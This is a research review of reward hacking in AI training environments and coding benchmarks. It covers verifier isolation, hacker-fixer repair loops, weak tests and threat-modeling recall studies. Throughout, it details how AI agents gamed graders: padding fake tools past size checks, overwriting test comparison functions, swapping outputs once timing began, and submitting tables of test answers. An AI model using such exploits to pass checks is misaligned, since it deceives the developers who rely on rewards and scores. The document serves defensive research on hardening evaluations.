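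Other patches were lists of forbidden things. On SWE-bench Verified, the harness rejected any submission that touched conftest.py or several other files that Python or PyTest loads automatically. The new exploit added a module with an ordinary name and one line of code to import it. On SkillsBench, the patch deleted replacement tools smaller than 4 kilobytes, so the new exploit padded its fake tools with comments to get them past that size. Both new exploits are similar to the originals, as Yudkowsky would expect.

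Wang and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of a lasting patch is whether the data the grader reads comes from a different user account, process or container than the policy's. When the data comes from the policy's own account, process or container, Wang and colleagues call the flaws "design choices to be undone".

Their ten cases don't divide cleanly into benchmarks that have this separation and benchmarks that fail for lack of it. They put AgentBench and OSWorld in both groups. MLE-bench has the separation, because the patch moved the private answers to a machine the agent can't reach, but 74 of its 75 tasks stayed hackable. The test files still contained the row numbers from the original competition data, which is public, so an agent with internet access could look up the answers. A boundary therefore has to block the policy's access to the answers as well as to the grader.

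After patching, 80% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified were hackable, compared with 23% in SWE-bench Pro. Much of this gap comes from the mix of languages. The new exploit worked on 171 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, or 64%, and on none of the 465 tasks in other languages. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to structural changes in the patched SWE-bench Pro, which had a read-only workspace, no network access and a log parser outside the container. But in both benchmarks the policy's code still ran in the same process as the Python tests, which probably explains why the Python figures are fairly close.

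Wang and colleagues then ran three rounds of patching and attack on the four benchmarks where the first patch had worked best. The share of hackable tasks fell each round, ending at zero on OSWorld and WebArena and below 10% on the other two. They describe all four benchmarks as better designed, but they selected them by their results in the first test, so the experiment can't independently show that good design makes patches last. The flaws that remained on OSWorld and WebArena after the first patch do support their explanation, though. Accepting an answer that contains every number is a mistake in one scoring rule, and a programmer can correct it without moving any part of the system.

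### Moving the verifier into its own container

Zeng and colleagues automated the redesign. Their method converts an existing task in four steps:

1. A script runs the task's reference solution in a throwaway container and records which files changed. These files, along with others that the tests refer to, form a list of expected outputs.
2. The harness builds a second container for the verifier from a clean copy of the original environment and adds the tests.
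3. After a rollout, the harness copies only the listed outputs into the second container and runs the tests there.
4. A solver agent that can consult the reference solution attempts the converted task, to confirm that the move hasn't broken it.

The harness lets only items on the output list cross the boundary. This list is the whitelist that Coral prefers to a list of blocked attacks. A fake shell, a replaced download program or a background process that waits for the test script stays in the policy's container, where the verifier never uses it.

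The initial list is deliberately generous and usually includes the entire folder the policy worked in, because a narrower list would cause legitimate solutions to fail if they created an extra file. A generous list also lets through files that can do harm, such as altered tests, so the boundary needs tightening afterward.

Zeng and colleagues redesign the boundary with a hacker-fixer loop. It resembles the one Zhong and colleagues built, but the fixer can now change the output list as well as the verifier and the policy's container. The hacker can read the verifier's code and the output list. Zeng and colleagues ran the loop for up to fifteen rounds with GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than the ones they later used to test the results.

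Each proposed repair must pass three stages of review. First, an AI reviewer compares the task before and after, and rejects the repair if it removes a meaningful check, hides the tests or changes what counts as finishing the task. The harness then replays known honest solutions, which must all still pass. Finally, a new solver agent attempts the task without seeing the reference solution or the verifier. If the repair fails at any stage, the fixer gets the reasons and tries again, and the last accepted version stays in place.

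The pytorch-model-cli task shows why replaying old solutions isn't enough. The agent must write a command-line program that classifies images. The fixer narrowed the output list, and all eleven stored solutions still passed. But a new solver wrote an honest solution that depended on a helper file, cli_tool.py, which the fixer had removed from the list. That solution failed, so the harness rejected the repair. The fixer then put the file back on the list and kept its new checks on the images.

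### Results on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks

Zeng and colleagues tested each version of the environments with three stronger models, which had three attempts per task in each condition. "Separation alone" means the verifier has moved but the loop has not yet run. The figures are the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Attacker and version | Honest solutions | Blind attacks | Hinted attacks | Verifier-aware attacks |
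|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, original | 90.5 | 43.5 | 88.2 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, separation alone | 91.2 | 19.9 | 3.9 | 89.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after the loop | 92.5 | 7.8 | 2.3 | 49.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, separation alone | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, after the loop | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, original | 80.7 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 83.3 |
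| Gemini 3.1 Pro, separation alone | 81.4 | 19.9 | 3.3 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, after the loop | 79.1 | 8.2 | 1.0 | 40.2 |

The hinted attacks are the clearest evidence for redesign. The hints described eight known ways to take over the verifier's programs. Separation, a single design change, cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate with these hints from 88.2% to 3.9% without a separate patch for each attack, even though neither the conversion script nor the loop had been given the hints.

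After separation, all three models did worse with hints than without them. The models presumably tried the hinted exploits, which no longer worked, instead of looking for new ones. A low success rate for known attacks may therefore show only that the list of attacks is out of date.

Separation did little against attackers who could read the verifier. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 82.4% to 89.9%, although the other two models' rates fell slightly. The loop reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate to 49.3% of attempts, but Zeng and colleagues found that the model still succeeded at least once in three attempts on 61.8% of tasks.

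The blind attacks resemble a policy in training more closely than the verifier-aware attacks do, and the loop cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate with them from 19.9% to 7.8%. Over a long training run, though, a policy may learn some of what a verifier-aware attacker knows from the verifier's feedback.

Zeng and colleagues also ran the method with parts removed and tested the results with Claude Opus 5.

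| Version of the method | Honest solutions | Blind attacks | Hinted attacks | Verifier-aware attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
| Verifier stays in the policy's container | 91.2 | 33.3 | 82.0 | 92.8 |
| Output list never changes | 93.8 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 86.6 |
| Hacker can't read the verifier | 93.8 | 25.8 | 15.7 | 91.2 |
| No checks on repairs | 71.2 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 57.5 |

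Without separation, fifteen rounds of patching reduced the success rate of hinted attacks only from 95.4% to 82.0%. This is consistent with the results of BenchJack's patches on Terminal-Bench. The first version of the boundary also needed improvement, since attacks succeeded more often when the fixer couldn't change the output list.

The hardening was cheap. Running the models cost about $153 for 105 tasks, or $1.45 per task, not counting some of the calls to the AI judge and reviewer.

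These 102 tasks are ones that GPT-5.6 Luna could both solve and hack, so the original rates overstate how hackable Terminal-Bench is as a whole. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged which successful attempts were hacks, including its own. That could distort the rates somewhat, but it can hardly explain a drop from 88.2% to 3.9%.

### When the verifier has to run the policy's code

A separate container keeps the policy's tools away from the tests, but submitted code that the tests run can still interfere with them from inside the verifier.

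KernelBench, the collection of graphics-processor tasks, is an extreme case because the reward depends on how fast the submitted code runs. Zeng and colleagues therefore timed the code in a separate process, in addition to using a separate container. GPT-5.6 Sol's blind success rate fell from 85.5% to zero before the loop made any repairs. But its verifier-aware rate stayed at 96.9%, and the loop reduced it only to 62.9%.

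In one of these tasks, the agent has to speed up a program that averages the values in a large array. The attacks changed as the fixer, here GPT-5.6 Terra, closed each route:

1. The hacker replaced the saved correct answers with zeros and returned zeros. The fixer restricted the output list to the solution file.
2. The hacker read the saved answers and returned those. The fixer made the verifier run the submission before producing any answers.
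3. The hacker changed the reference program while its own code was running. The fixer gave the submission an unprivileged user account and protected the reference program.
4. The hacker gave correct results during the correctness check, then switched to cheap zeros once timing began. The fixer checked the output of every timed run.
5. The hacker computed the answer once and reused it, because every timed run had the same input. The fixer supplied a new input each time.

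The first three repairs moved or strengthened a boundary, and the last two corrected what the verifier measured. The hacker then failed three times in a row, and the loop labeled the task robust. Claude Opus 5 later found another exploit, which did the real work on the CPU and gave the GPU only tiny jobs. The profiler timed only the GPU, so the verifier measured something slightly different from what the designer wanted, even though no output crossed the boundary that shouldn't have.

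### A fixed list against repeated search

The same study comes closest to comparing a list written in advance with continued search. To build the fixed list, the hacker attacked each separated environment up to 45 times and saved up to 15 successful attacks. The fixer then saw all the saved attacks and made one repair. Zeng and colleagues tested this with and without the checks on repairs, again using Claude Opus 5 as the attacker.

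| Version | Honest solutions | Blind attacks | Hinted attacks | Verifier-aware attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation alone | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| Fixed list, with checks | 93.8 | 24.5 | 15.4 | 83.3 |
| Fixed list, without checks | 83.0 | 18.6 | 8.8 | 72.5 |
| Repeated search, two rounds | 92.8 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 76.8 |
| Repeated search, fifteen rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

In their main discussion, Zeng and colleagues compare repeated search with the fixed list without checks, at 72.5%. The unchecked list also rejected more honest work, so the fixed list with checks, at 83.3%, is a fairer comparison. Against the checked list, repeated search has an advantage of about 20 percentage points instead of 9.

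Repeated search also cost six times as much, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from adapting to each repair. However, two rounds allow at most six attacks, compared with the 45 used to build the fixed list, and still led to a lower attack rate than the checked fixed list. The number of attacks therefore can't fully explain the gain, although the repeated version had more chances to make repairs.

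A task based on a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, shows what the fixed list missed. In the separated environment, the easiest exploit was to submit altered tests along with the code. Both versions of the method added protected tests to stop this. In the repeated version, the hacker then attacked the protected tests by disabling the function from NumPy, a numerical library, that they used to compare results. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, but the hacker overwrote that too, so the fixer put the comparisons directly into the tests. Later attacks made up answers for the tested cases, skipped tests or ended the program early.

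The fixed-list version still relied on the NumPy function. Claude Opus 5 beat that version in all three attempts but failed in all three against the version produced by repeated search.

An attacker has no reason to tamper with a comparison function while it can replace the whole test file. In Schneier's terms, the search finds the easiest branch of the attack tree first, and others appear only after someone closes it. The fixer wrote the comparison function after the search began, so no list made beforehand could have included an attack on it. Designers who list threats once, before they fix anything, would miss both the attacks that appear after a fix and the attacks on the fix itself.

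A fixed list is still useful, since even the checked version reduced all three kinds of attack. A list written by people would differ from this one. The hacker had the verifier's code and attacked every task separately, which few human teams could do, but people might think of exploits the hacker missed.

### Weak tests on the right side of the boundary

Even if the verifier is perfectly isolated, the tests are unmodified and the policy can't find the answer anywhere, a patch that gets every leap day wrong can still pass the tests. The harness is supposed to let that patch cross the boundary.

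Separation therefore helped less on SETA's automatically generated tasks, reducing Gemini 3.1 Pro's blind success rate only from 71.2% to 63.2% on 155 of them. The loop brought the rate down to 27.5%, but the share of honest solutions that passed also fell, from 92.5% to 84.5%. In several tasks that Zeng and colleagues inspected, the hacker's submissions were made-up reports or recovered files that contained little more than the marker the test checked for.

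In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tested whether 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks could be hacked. For each task, an attacking model received the bug report, the tests that the repair had to pass and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix. It proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug, and Rajan ran the ones it was most confident about.

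A patch that passes the tests may be correct, because the attacker may have solved the problem by accident. To check, Rajan compared each passing patch with the developers' fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs that another model had chosen. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the fix on any of those inputs.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Differs on a case from the bug report |
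|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the developers' fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

For example, one task concerned security settings for database connections. The attacker's patch applied those settings only when the file names exactly matched the ones used in the test.

Rajan originally reported that Claude Sonnet 4 could hack 28.6% of tasks, but comparing the patches with the developers' own fixes showed that on three of the fourteen tasks, the only passing patches were effectively the real fix. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" duplicated it. An audit that counts every pass by an agent told to cheat will therefore overestimate the number of weak tests.

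The 57.8% figure is also too high as a guide to training, because a policy wouldn't see part of the answer. The last row is closer to a policy's situation during training. Even there, a difference in behavior isn't always an error, since some bugs have more than one valid fix. A stricter estimate is 10.2%, the share of tasks with a difference on a case from the bug report. All 49 tasks come from two Python projects, Astropy and Django, so the rates may not apply to the rest of SWE-bench.

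Wrong patches also pass tests when nobody asks for them. Rajan examined the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers had kept 5,016 records of agents' work because the resulting patches passed the tests, so the tests served as a reward. Rajan ran 873 of these patches beside the correct fix, and 169 gave a different result on a case that the bug report described. An AI reviewer judged 60 of those 169 to be wrong (6.9% of the 873) and most of the others to be harmless variations. Other AI reviews put the share of wrong patches between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person checked the verdicts. In a second training set, R2E-Gym, the rate was 5.4%.

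One of the wrong patches matched the random numbers that the test would generate to expected answers stored in a table. Another removed a login service's requirement for a secure connection. Neither had to get past an isolated verifier, because the tests didn't check for these faults.

Rajan's attempts to repair weak tests with AI had mixed results. When a model wrote new tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the developers' own fix. An AI judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as fixed by one set of repairs, but running the tests confirmed only one. A later version did better by running every new test against both the correct fix and the wrong patch. It produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-agent-LM-32B data. So designers can repair weak tests, but they have to do it task by task, and each new test may block only the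 wrong patch that prompted it.

Two newer benchmarks suggest that the harness and the tests need separate work. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, Rajan asked an attacker to target the harness specifically, and every such attack failed except one that switched off a check in a proof-verification program. On SWE-bench Pro V2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks, even though engineers had spent 404 hours repairing or removing tasks from the original benchmark. One of those tasks called for a program that rewrites database queries, and the attacker instead submitted a table of the sixteen queries in the tests.

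### Outcomes the verifier can't observe

With weak tests, a better test could at least tell a right answer from a wrong one. Sometimes the evidence for such a test doesn't exist. Let s(τ) stand for everything the verifier can inspect after a rollout τ. Suppose that two rollouts leave the same evidence but only the first does the task:

s(τ₁) = s(τ₂)  while  V(τ₁) = 1 and V(τ₂) = 0

If two rollouts deserve different rewards but produce the same evidence, a verifier that calculates the reward from that evidence will be wrong about at least one of them, however many tests of that evidence the designer adds.

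One Terminal-Bench task asks for secure deletion with `shred`, but the container has no access to the underlying storage, so the verifier can't confirm that the file was securely deleted. Moving the verifier to a second container wouldn't help, because a deleted file leaves nothing to copy there.

Zeng and colleagues describe a similar case in which the agent had to record network traffic and report which addresses a program contacted. It read the addresses from the program's source code instead, and the verifier received only the report. This is a legitimate shortcut if the designer cares only about the addresses, but if the task is supposed to teach a policy to record traffic, the verifier needs evidence that the report doesn't contain.

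A tighter boundary can even remove evidence. In another task, the agent had to write a script that clones a disk image. Its script made a hard link, which gives the same stored data a second name without copying anything. The verifier compared the contents of the two files, which matched. A better test could detect the link in the agent's container by checking whether both names point to the same data. But if a harness copied the two files separately into the verifier's container, they would become independent files, and the same test run there would miss the link.

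For secure deletion, the designer could give the verifier access to the disk beneath the container, or have a program outside the policy's control record which commands ran. A record that `shred` ran would not be enough, because the policy could have run it on a different file. Otherwise, the designer can change the task to ask for something the verifier can observe, or leave the task out of training.

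## How much human threat modeling finds and misses

The argument over lists depends partly on a number: the share of a system's threats that a careful team writes down before release. Security researchers have tried to measure it, mostly in classrooms. They give several teams the same system, ask them to apply a method such as STRIDE, and compare each team's list with a reference list that the researchers treat as complete. They then calculate:

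precision = correct threats reported / all threats reported

recall = correct threats reported / all threats on the reference list

A team with a recall of 0.36 has missed 64% of the threats on the reference list. That list can include only threats that someone has thought of, so the meaning of recall depends on who wrote the list and how.

### STRIDE with the answers on the desk

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, ten teams of about four analyzed a system for publishing newspapers online, which had no security controls yet. They worked for four hours in a supervised lab and then had about ten days to finish at home. The average team spent 25 hours in total, about half of it writing up the threats.

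The average team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 wrong ones, and missed 38.7. Its members found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 when the time spent writing is included. On average, 19% of the reported threats were wrong, and the teams missed 64% of the threats on the reference list.

Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. The two best teams raise the average, and the median team found only about 26% of the list. Teams that rated the search as harder found more threats (a rank correlation of 0.81, though with only ten teams), but teams that spent more hours did not. The students' answers suggested that they didn't realize how much they had missed.

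In the third year, four more teams analyzed a version of the system with login and permission controls. They found 0.5 correct threats per hour and missed 69% of the threats on the list, and 24% of the threats they reported were wrong.

The reference list came from a catalog in a book on STRIDE. The catalog has twelve "threat trees" whose leaves are concrete threats, and two of the researchers decided which leaves applied to the newspaper system. The students had the same catalog and instructions to use it, but still missed about two-thirds of the threats that applied. Scandariato and colleagues looked for threats that every team missed and found none. They think the number of threats overwhelmed the teams, especially for denial of service, which has 20 leaves.

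This scoring makes the teams look better because a threat outside the catalog can't count as missed. If the newspaper had a loophole like the shop's refund rule, no team would have lost credit for overlooking it, but a team that noticed it wouldn't have gained any either, since only threats that matched a leaf counted as correct. Skipping minor threats on purpose also lowered a team's score, because every leaf counted the same.

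Even so, STRIDE seems to have improved the students' work. The assignment explicitly asked the third-year teams to write login and permission requirements before they used STRIDE, but all four just assumed that users would log in somehow. After the STRIDE analysis, they required strong passwords, protected connections and sessions that expire. There was no control group, and the students had by then thought about the system for longer, so STRIDE may not account for all of the improvement.

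### Checking parts or checking exchanges

Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested two versions of STRIDE with 110 first-year master's students. In one four-hour lab session, teams analyzed a set of home sensors connected to a cloud service. Fourteen teams used STRIDE per element, which checks each part of the system diagram by itself, and thirteen used STRIDE per interaction, which checks each exchange between two parts.

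| Study and group | Teams | Correct threats per hour | Reported threats that were wrong | Reference list missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper, no security controls | 10 | 1.8 | 19% | 64% |
| Newspaper, with login controls | 4 | 0.5 | 24% | 69% |
| Home sensors, per element | 14 | 4.35 | 40% | 38% |
| Home sensors, per interaction | 13 | 3.27 | 40% | 51% |

In this experiment, checking each part gave a recall of 0.62, compared with 0.49 for checking exchanges, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). The two versions did not differ significantly in speed or precision. Shostack had written that they lead to the same number of threats.

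The two studies seem to count hours differently, which may explain why the sensor teams look more than twice as fast as the newspaper teams. The newspaper teams added up the hours of all their members. Each sensor team reported about 3.5 to 4 hours from a four-hour session, which must be elapsed time. With four students per team, their 4.35 threats per hour is about 1.1 per person per hour.

Tuma made a separate reference list for each team, based on the diagram that the team had drawn. This was fairer than a single list because the diagrams differed, but threats to a component that a team forgot to draw presumably weren't counted as missed. The lists also left out any threats that Tuma didn't think of. On the other hand, a threat counted as correct only if it had the right location, the right STRIDE category and a plausible attacker. The categories overlap, so some teams may have lost credit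 for a sensible threat because they put it in the wrong one.

The teams concentrated on the edges of the system and on well-known attacks such as phishing. They correctly identified more threats from outsiders than from insiders, and the insider threats they reported were often unrealistic. This matters for training environments because a policy in training is an insider that already works inside the environment.

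### Attack trees, misuse cases and working professionals

Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases in an experiment with 63 students. According to Scandariato and colleagues' summary, the students tended to identify more threats with attack trees but liked both methods equally. Opdahl and Sindre didn't check whether the threats were correct or relevant, or compare them with a reference list of threats, so the experiment shows which method produces longer lists but not how much either one misses.

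*Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Karpati, Redda and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison with practitioners, who also found more threats with attack trees. The researchers consider the methods complementary, which makes sense because attack trees start from the attacker's goal and misuse cases from the system's functions.

Professionals might do better than the students in the classroom studies, but the few direct comparisons don't suggest a large gap. In *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security*, security experts and graduate students analyzed the same case using bow-tie diagrams, which put an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. The students covered most of the experts' threats and added others.

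*Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE in a study of professionals at two automotive organizations. eSTRIDE is a version of STRIDE that starts with the system's valuable assets and follows whole scenarios instead of single parts. Both methods produced the same number of threats in the same time, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. Security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results. With 15 participants in four teams, the study is weak evidence about either method, but it shows that two lists of equal length can differ in usefulness, which recall doesn't measure.

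### Four ways of testing the same software

Threat modelers usually work from a design. Researchers have also compared methods for finding flaws in finished software, where a tester can confirm that a flaw is real.

Austin (2011), in *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems*, applied four methods of finding vulnerabilities to two systems that clinics use for patient records, OpenEMR and Tolven eCHR. In exploratory testing, people attack the running system using their own judgment. In systematic testing, they follow a written plan, here 137 tests that other researchers had derived from the functional requirements. In automated penetration testing, a program attacks the running system, and in static analysis, a program searches the source code for risky patterns.

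| Method | Flaws in OpenEMR | Hours | Flaws in Tolven eCHR | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing | 12 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Systematic testing | 63 | 67 | 37 | 67 |
| Automated penetration testing | 710 | 10 | 22 | 1 |
| Static analysis | 1,321 | 40 | 50 | 18 |

(The hours for systematic testing include 60 to develop the plan, which both systems shared. For the automated methods, they are the time people spent sorting real flaws from false alarms.)

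Systematic testing found the most design flaws, which Austin defines as problems with a system's architecture rather than its code. He classified 83 of the 100 flaws it found as design flaws, whereas exploratory testing found one design flaw. This is the best evidence here for writing scenarios in advance, because the test plan is the closest of the four methods to a list of abuse cases. But 66 of the 83 were audit problems, meaning that the system didn't properly record what its users did. A tester can find such omissions by going through the requirements one at a time, so they don't show that a written plan is good at finding rules that permit an outcome nobody wanted.

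The methods found almost entirely different flaws. Of the 1,371 flaws that static analysis found, exploratory testing also found 5, automated penetration testing 5 and systematic testing 6. Two students in a class at the same university later found flaws in Tolven eCHR that all four methods had missed, including several form fields that would run an attacker's code. Austin couldn't calculate recall because he had no complete list of the flaws.

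The lack of overlap depends partly on what counts as one flaw. Static analysis found 984 places in OpenEMR where an attacker could slip a command into a database query, and automated testing found 214. Austin found no matches between the two sets. However, OpenEMR ran all its queries through one function that didn't check its input properly, so most of these flaws probably had the same cause. A reviewer who counted causes would say that both methods had found the same mistake, and that repairing one function would fix most of the flaws.

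Later studies support the general result. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (Austin, Holmgreen and Williams, 2013) added a third health record system and again found that each method identified a largely separate set of flaws. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) applied the same four methods to OpenMRS, a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code, and found that every method identified flaws the others missed.

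The two studies agreed less on how the methods ranked. Exploratory testing was the least productive method in Austin's study, but Elder and colleagues found more severe flaws with it, and their manual methods found roughly as many flaws per hour as the automated ones, or more. A team choosing a single method therefore can't rely on either ranking, although both studies suggest that adding a different method will find flaws the first one missed.

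Austin also examined the checklist used by an organization that certified many American health record systems. Of the 286 criteria, 46 concerned security, and most of those covered features such as passwords and encryption. The organization's test scripts would not have detected the common coding errors that Austin exploited. He recommended adding misuse cases, such as a patient trying to edit another patient's record.

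### Language models as threat modelers

If people miss half the threats on a list they could have looked up, a language model might find more because it doesn't get bored. Two recent studies tested part of this idea on threats to 5G mobile networks.

In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), five models assigned threats to STRIDE categories, with a highest accuracy of 72%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2 were more precise, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonar included more of the right categories but also more wrong ones. Their makers have since released much stronger models, so these scores are out of date.

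*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models, some adapted to telecommunications or cybersecurity, in 52 configurations. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were "neither consistent nor sufficient for reliable threat modelling". Some answers were invalid.

Both studies measured how well a model labels a threat that someone else has already described, so neither gives a recall figure to compare with the students' 36% or 62%. Labeling is also a poor test of usefulness. Some of the labels counted as errors may be reasonable readings, and a designer who knows that the policy can overwrite the reward file doesn't need to know which category that falls under. The hacker agents that Zhong and colleagues used are better evidence of what models can contribute, because a working exploit is easier to check than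 a label.

### What environment builders do by hand

Builders of training environments and benchmarks also review their work by hand, but their published figures are much harder to interpret. In Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Pro V2 and Xiaomi's environments, AI attackers found exploits that remained after the builders' reviews and repairs.

These cases show that careful reviewers miss exploits, but not what share they miss, because nobody has published how many flaws the reviewers caught. By the lower count, Terminal-Bench's reviewers missed 13 flawed tasks. If they had fixed 13 others before release, they would have caught half of the flawed tasks, and if they had fixed 117, they would have caught 90%. A project could work out what share its reviewers miss with little effort by logging each flaw they find and later running a hacker agent on the same tasks.

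### From ordinary software to training environments

The STRIDE experiments suggest that when a small team with a few hours of training goes through an ordinary software design once, it finds on average between 31% and 62% of the threats a specialist could name.

Teams probably find a smaller share of all real threats than of those on the reference list, but this isn't certain. The average newspaper team found 21 of about 60 threats on the list, or about 35%. Suppose the system had another 40 threats that weren't in the catalog. The team's true recall would be 21% if it found none of them and 41% if it found half. The published figure is an upper limit only if people are worse at finding threats outside the catalog than threats in it. That seems likely in general, since the catalog is meant to help people remember threats. It is less certain for logic flaws, because finding them depends on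 knowing what the system is for.

The figures would apply to an RL environment only if its flaws resembled the ones in the catalog. Flaws in the harness often do. A policy that forges a test log is tampering with data that crosses a trust boundary, and a STRIDE team might find this about as often as the students found tampering in the newspaper system. Weak tests don't resemble anything in the catalog, so these experiments provide little evidence of how many a reviewer would catch.

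Reviewers would also need a similar amount of time. The newspaper teams spent 25 hours on one system. At that rate, reviewing all 1,376 of SETA's command-line tasks would take about 34,400 hours, or 17 years of work for one person. A task is much smaller than a newspaper's publishing system, but even one hour each would take about eight months. Builders have time for a long review of what the tasks share but not of every task's tests, so recall is likely to be lower for the tests unless each task is very simple.

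The experiments also ended when the teams handed in their lists, so nobody attacked the newspaper system to see which of the missed threats an attacker would have found. Some of the 38.7 threats that the average team missed may have been too difficult or unrewarding for anyone to try, in which case missing them would have done the newspaper no harm. In training, the harm from a missed exploit depends on how often the policy comes across it and whether the verifier rewards it, and a student's recall score measures neither.

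## Whether optimizers find exploits that people did not list

The sceptic's expectation that a policy in training will find threats reviewers miss combines three claims. The weakest is that the policy tries more paths than people do. A stronger claim is that some of those paths are exploits nobody listed, and the strongest is that some of those exploits belong to classes nobody listed.

Suppose the designers of the bug-repair environment have listed conftest.py as a way to rewrite test results, and a policy does the same thing through another file. This new exploit has a known cause, isolation failure, which is one of BenchJack's eight classes. An exploit from a new class would work even after the designers had addressed all eight, including by isolating the verifier and hiding the answers.

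The claim that nobody listed an exploit can refer to the people who designed the system, everyone who tested it, or everyone who has ever described an exploit in public. Many exploits are new to a system's designers but already known to someone else.

### Rediscovering loopholes in 72 rule systems

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether RL finds loopholes in laws, contracts and other institutional rules. These rules resemble verifiers in that they reward measurable outcomes and only partly capture what their authors intended. The researchers' collection, SocioHack, simulates 72 rule systems of three types:

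- **Historical (32).** These come from real rules with documented loopholes, such as a US rule on when company insiders may trade shares. The researchers removed the later fixes and kept them as an answer key.
- **Synthetic (20).** GPT-5.1 wrote these around loopholes of a given type, and people checked that each loophole was present but not obvious.
- **Fictional (20).** These move the Synthetic systems to invented worlds, such as a magical academy, and keep the structure of the rules. A model can't rely on having read about the institutions.

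The shop's refund policy would work as a Historical environment. The researchers would withhold the later requirement that a clerk open the box, then see whether a model thought of returning a box of scrap for a refund.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy, an open-weight model called Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes six plans. Nobody asks it to look for loopholes.
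2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, matches each plan to a list of possible actions that the policy can't see. It then works out their consequences and calculates a score.
3. The RL update favors plans with higher rewards. A plan that breaks a rule gets zero. Any other plan gets η + q, where η is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, and q is its rank within the group on a scale from 0 to 1.
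4. The system turns each successful loophole into a new rule that closes it, and the policy sees that rule in the next round.

Each rule system got 60 attempts, in ten rounds of six plans. Liu and colleagues then calculated recall, the share of withheld fixes that close a loophole at least one plan used. They compared RL with three methods that had the same number of attempts but never updated the model.

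| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| 60 plans written in one pass | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules added | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search, which combines and alters plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

RL found 61.25% of these loopholes in 60 attempts. The people who wrote the real rules had left them open, whether or not they knew about them. But the same model found 53.75% without RL by writing 60 plans, and on the Fictional systems RL did 8.5 percentage points worse than this simpler method. The model therefore seems to have found most of the loopholes using abilities it already had, and the evidence that optimization helps it find more is mixed.

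Some of the Historical results may come from the language model's memory. Liu and colleagues collected the loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, and the model has probably read similar material. In an environment where a traveler tries to pay as little as possible for a flight, a single plan from RL matched nine of the ten withheld fixes. It combined tricks such as skipping the last leg of a cheaper connecting ticket, which travelers have discussed openly for years. Memory of particular institutions can't explain the Fictional results, although those loopholes belong to well-known types.

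The policy also missed 38.75% of the documented Historical loopholes. When the researchers extended training to 100 rounds on five Historical systems, recall ranged from 30% to 80%. Four other open-weight models, trained the same way for the usual ten rounds, found between 46% and 52% of the Historical loopholes. People had found all the Historical loopholes, but over years of real use rather than in 60 attempts. No human team attempted the same task, so the experiment can't show whether reviewers would have done better or worse than the policy.

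### What SocioHack counts as new

To measure novelty, Liu and colleagues removed near-duplicate strategies and calculated the share of the rest that matched none of the withheld fixes.

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 12.8% | 34.2% | 32.6% |
| Repeated prompting | 11.3% | 28.5% | 24.9% |
| Evolutionary search | 10.9% | 22.3% | 10.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash classified whether each strategy and fix concerned the same loophole. To check its labels, two people independently labeled 100 pairs from the Historical systems, and a third settled their disagreements. The model's labels matched the final human labels on 93 pairs, which is high given that the first two people agreed on 83.

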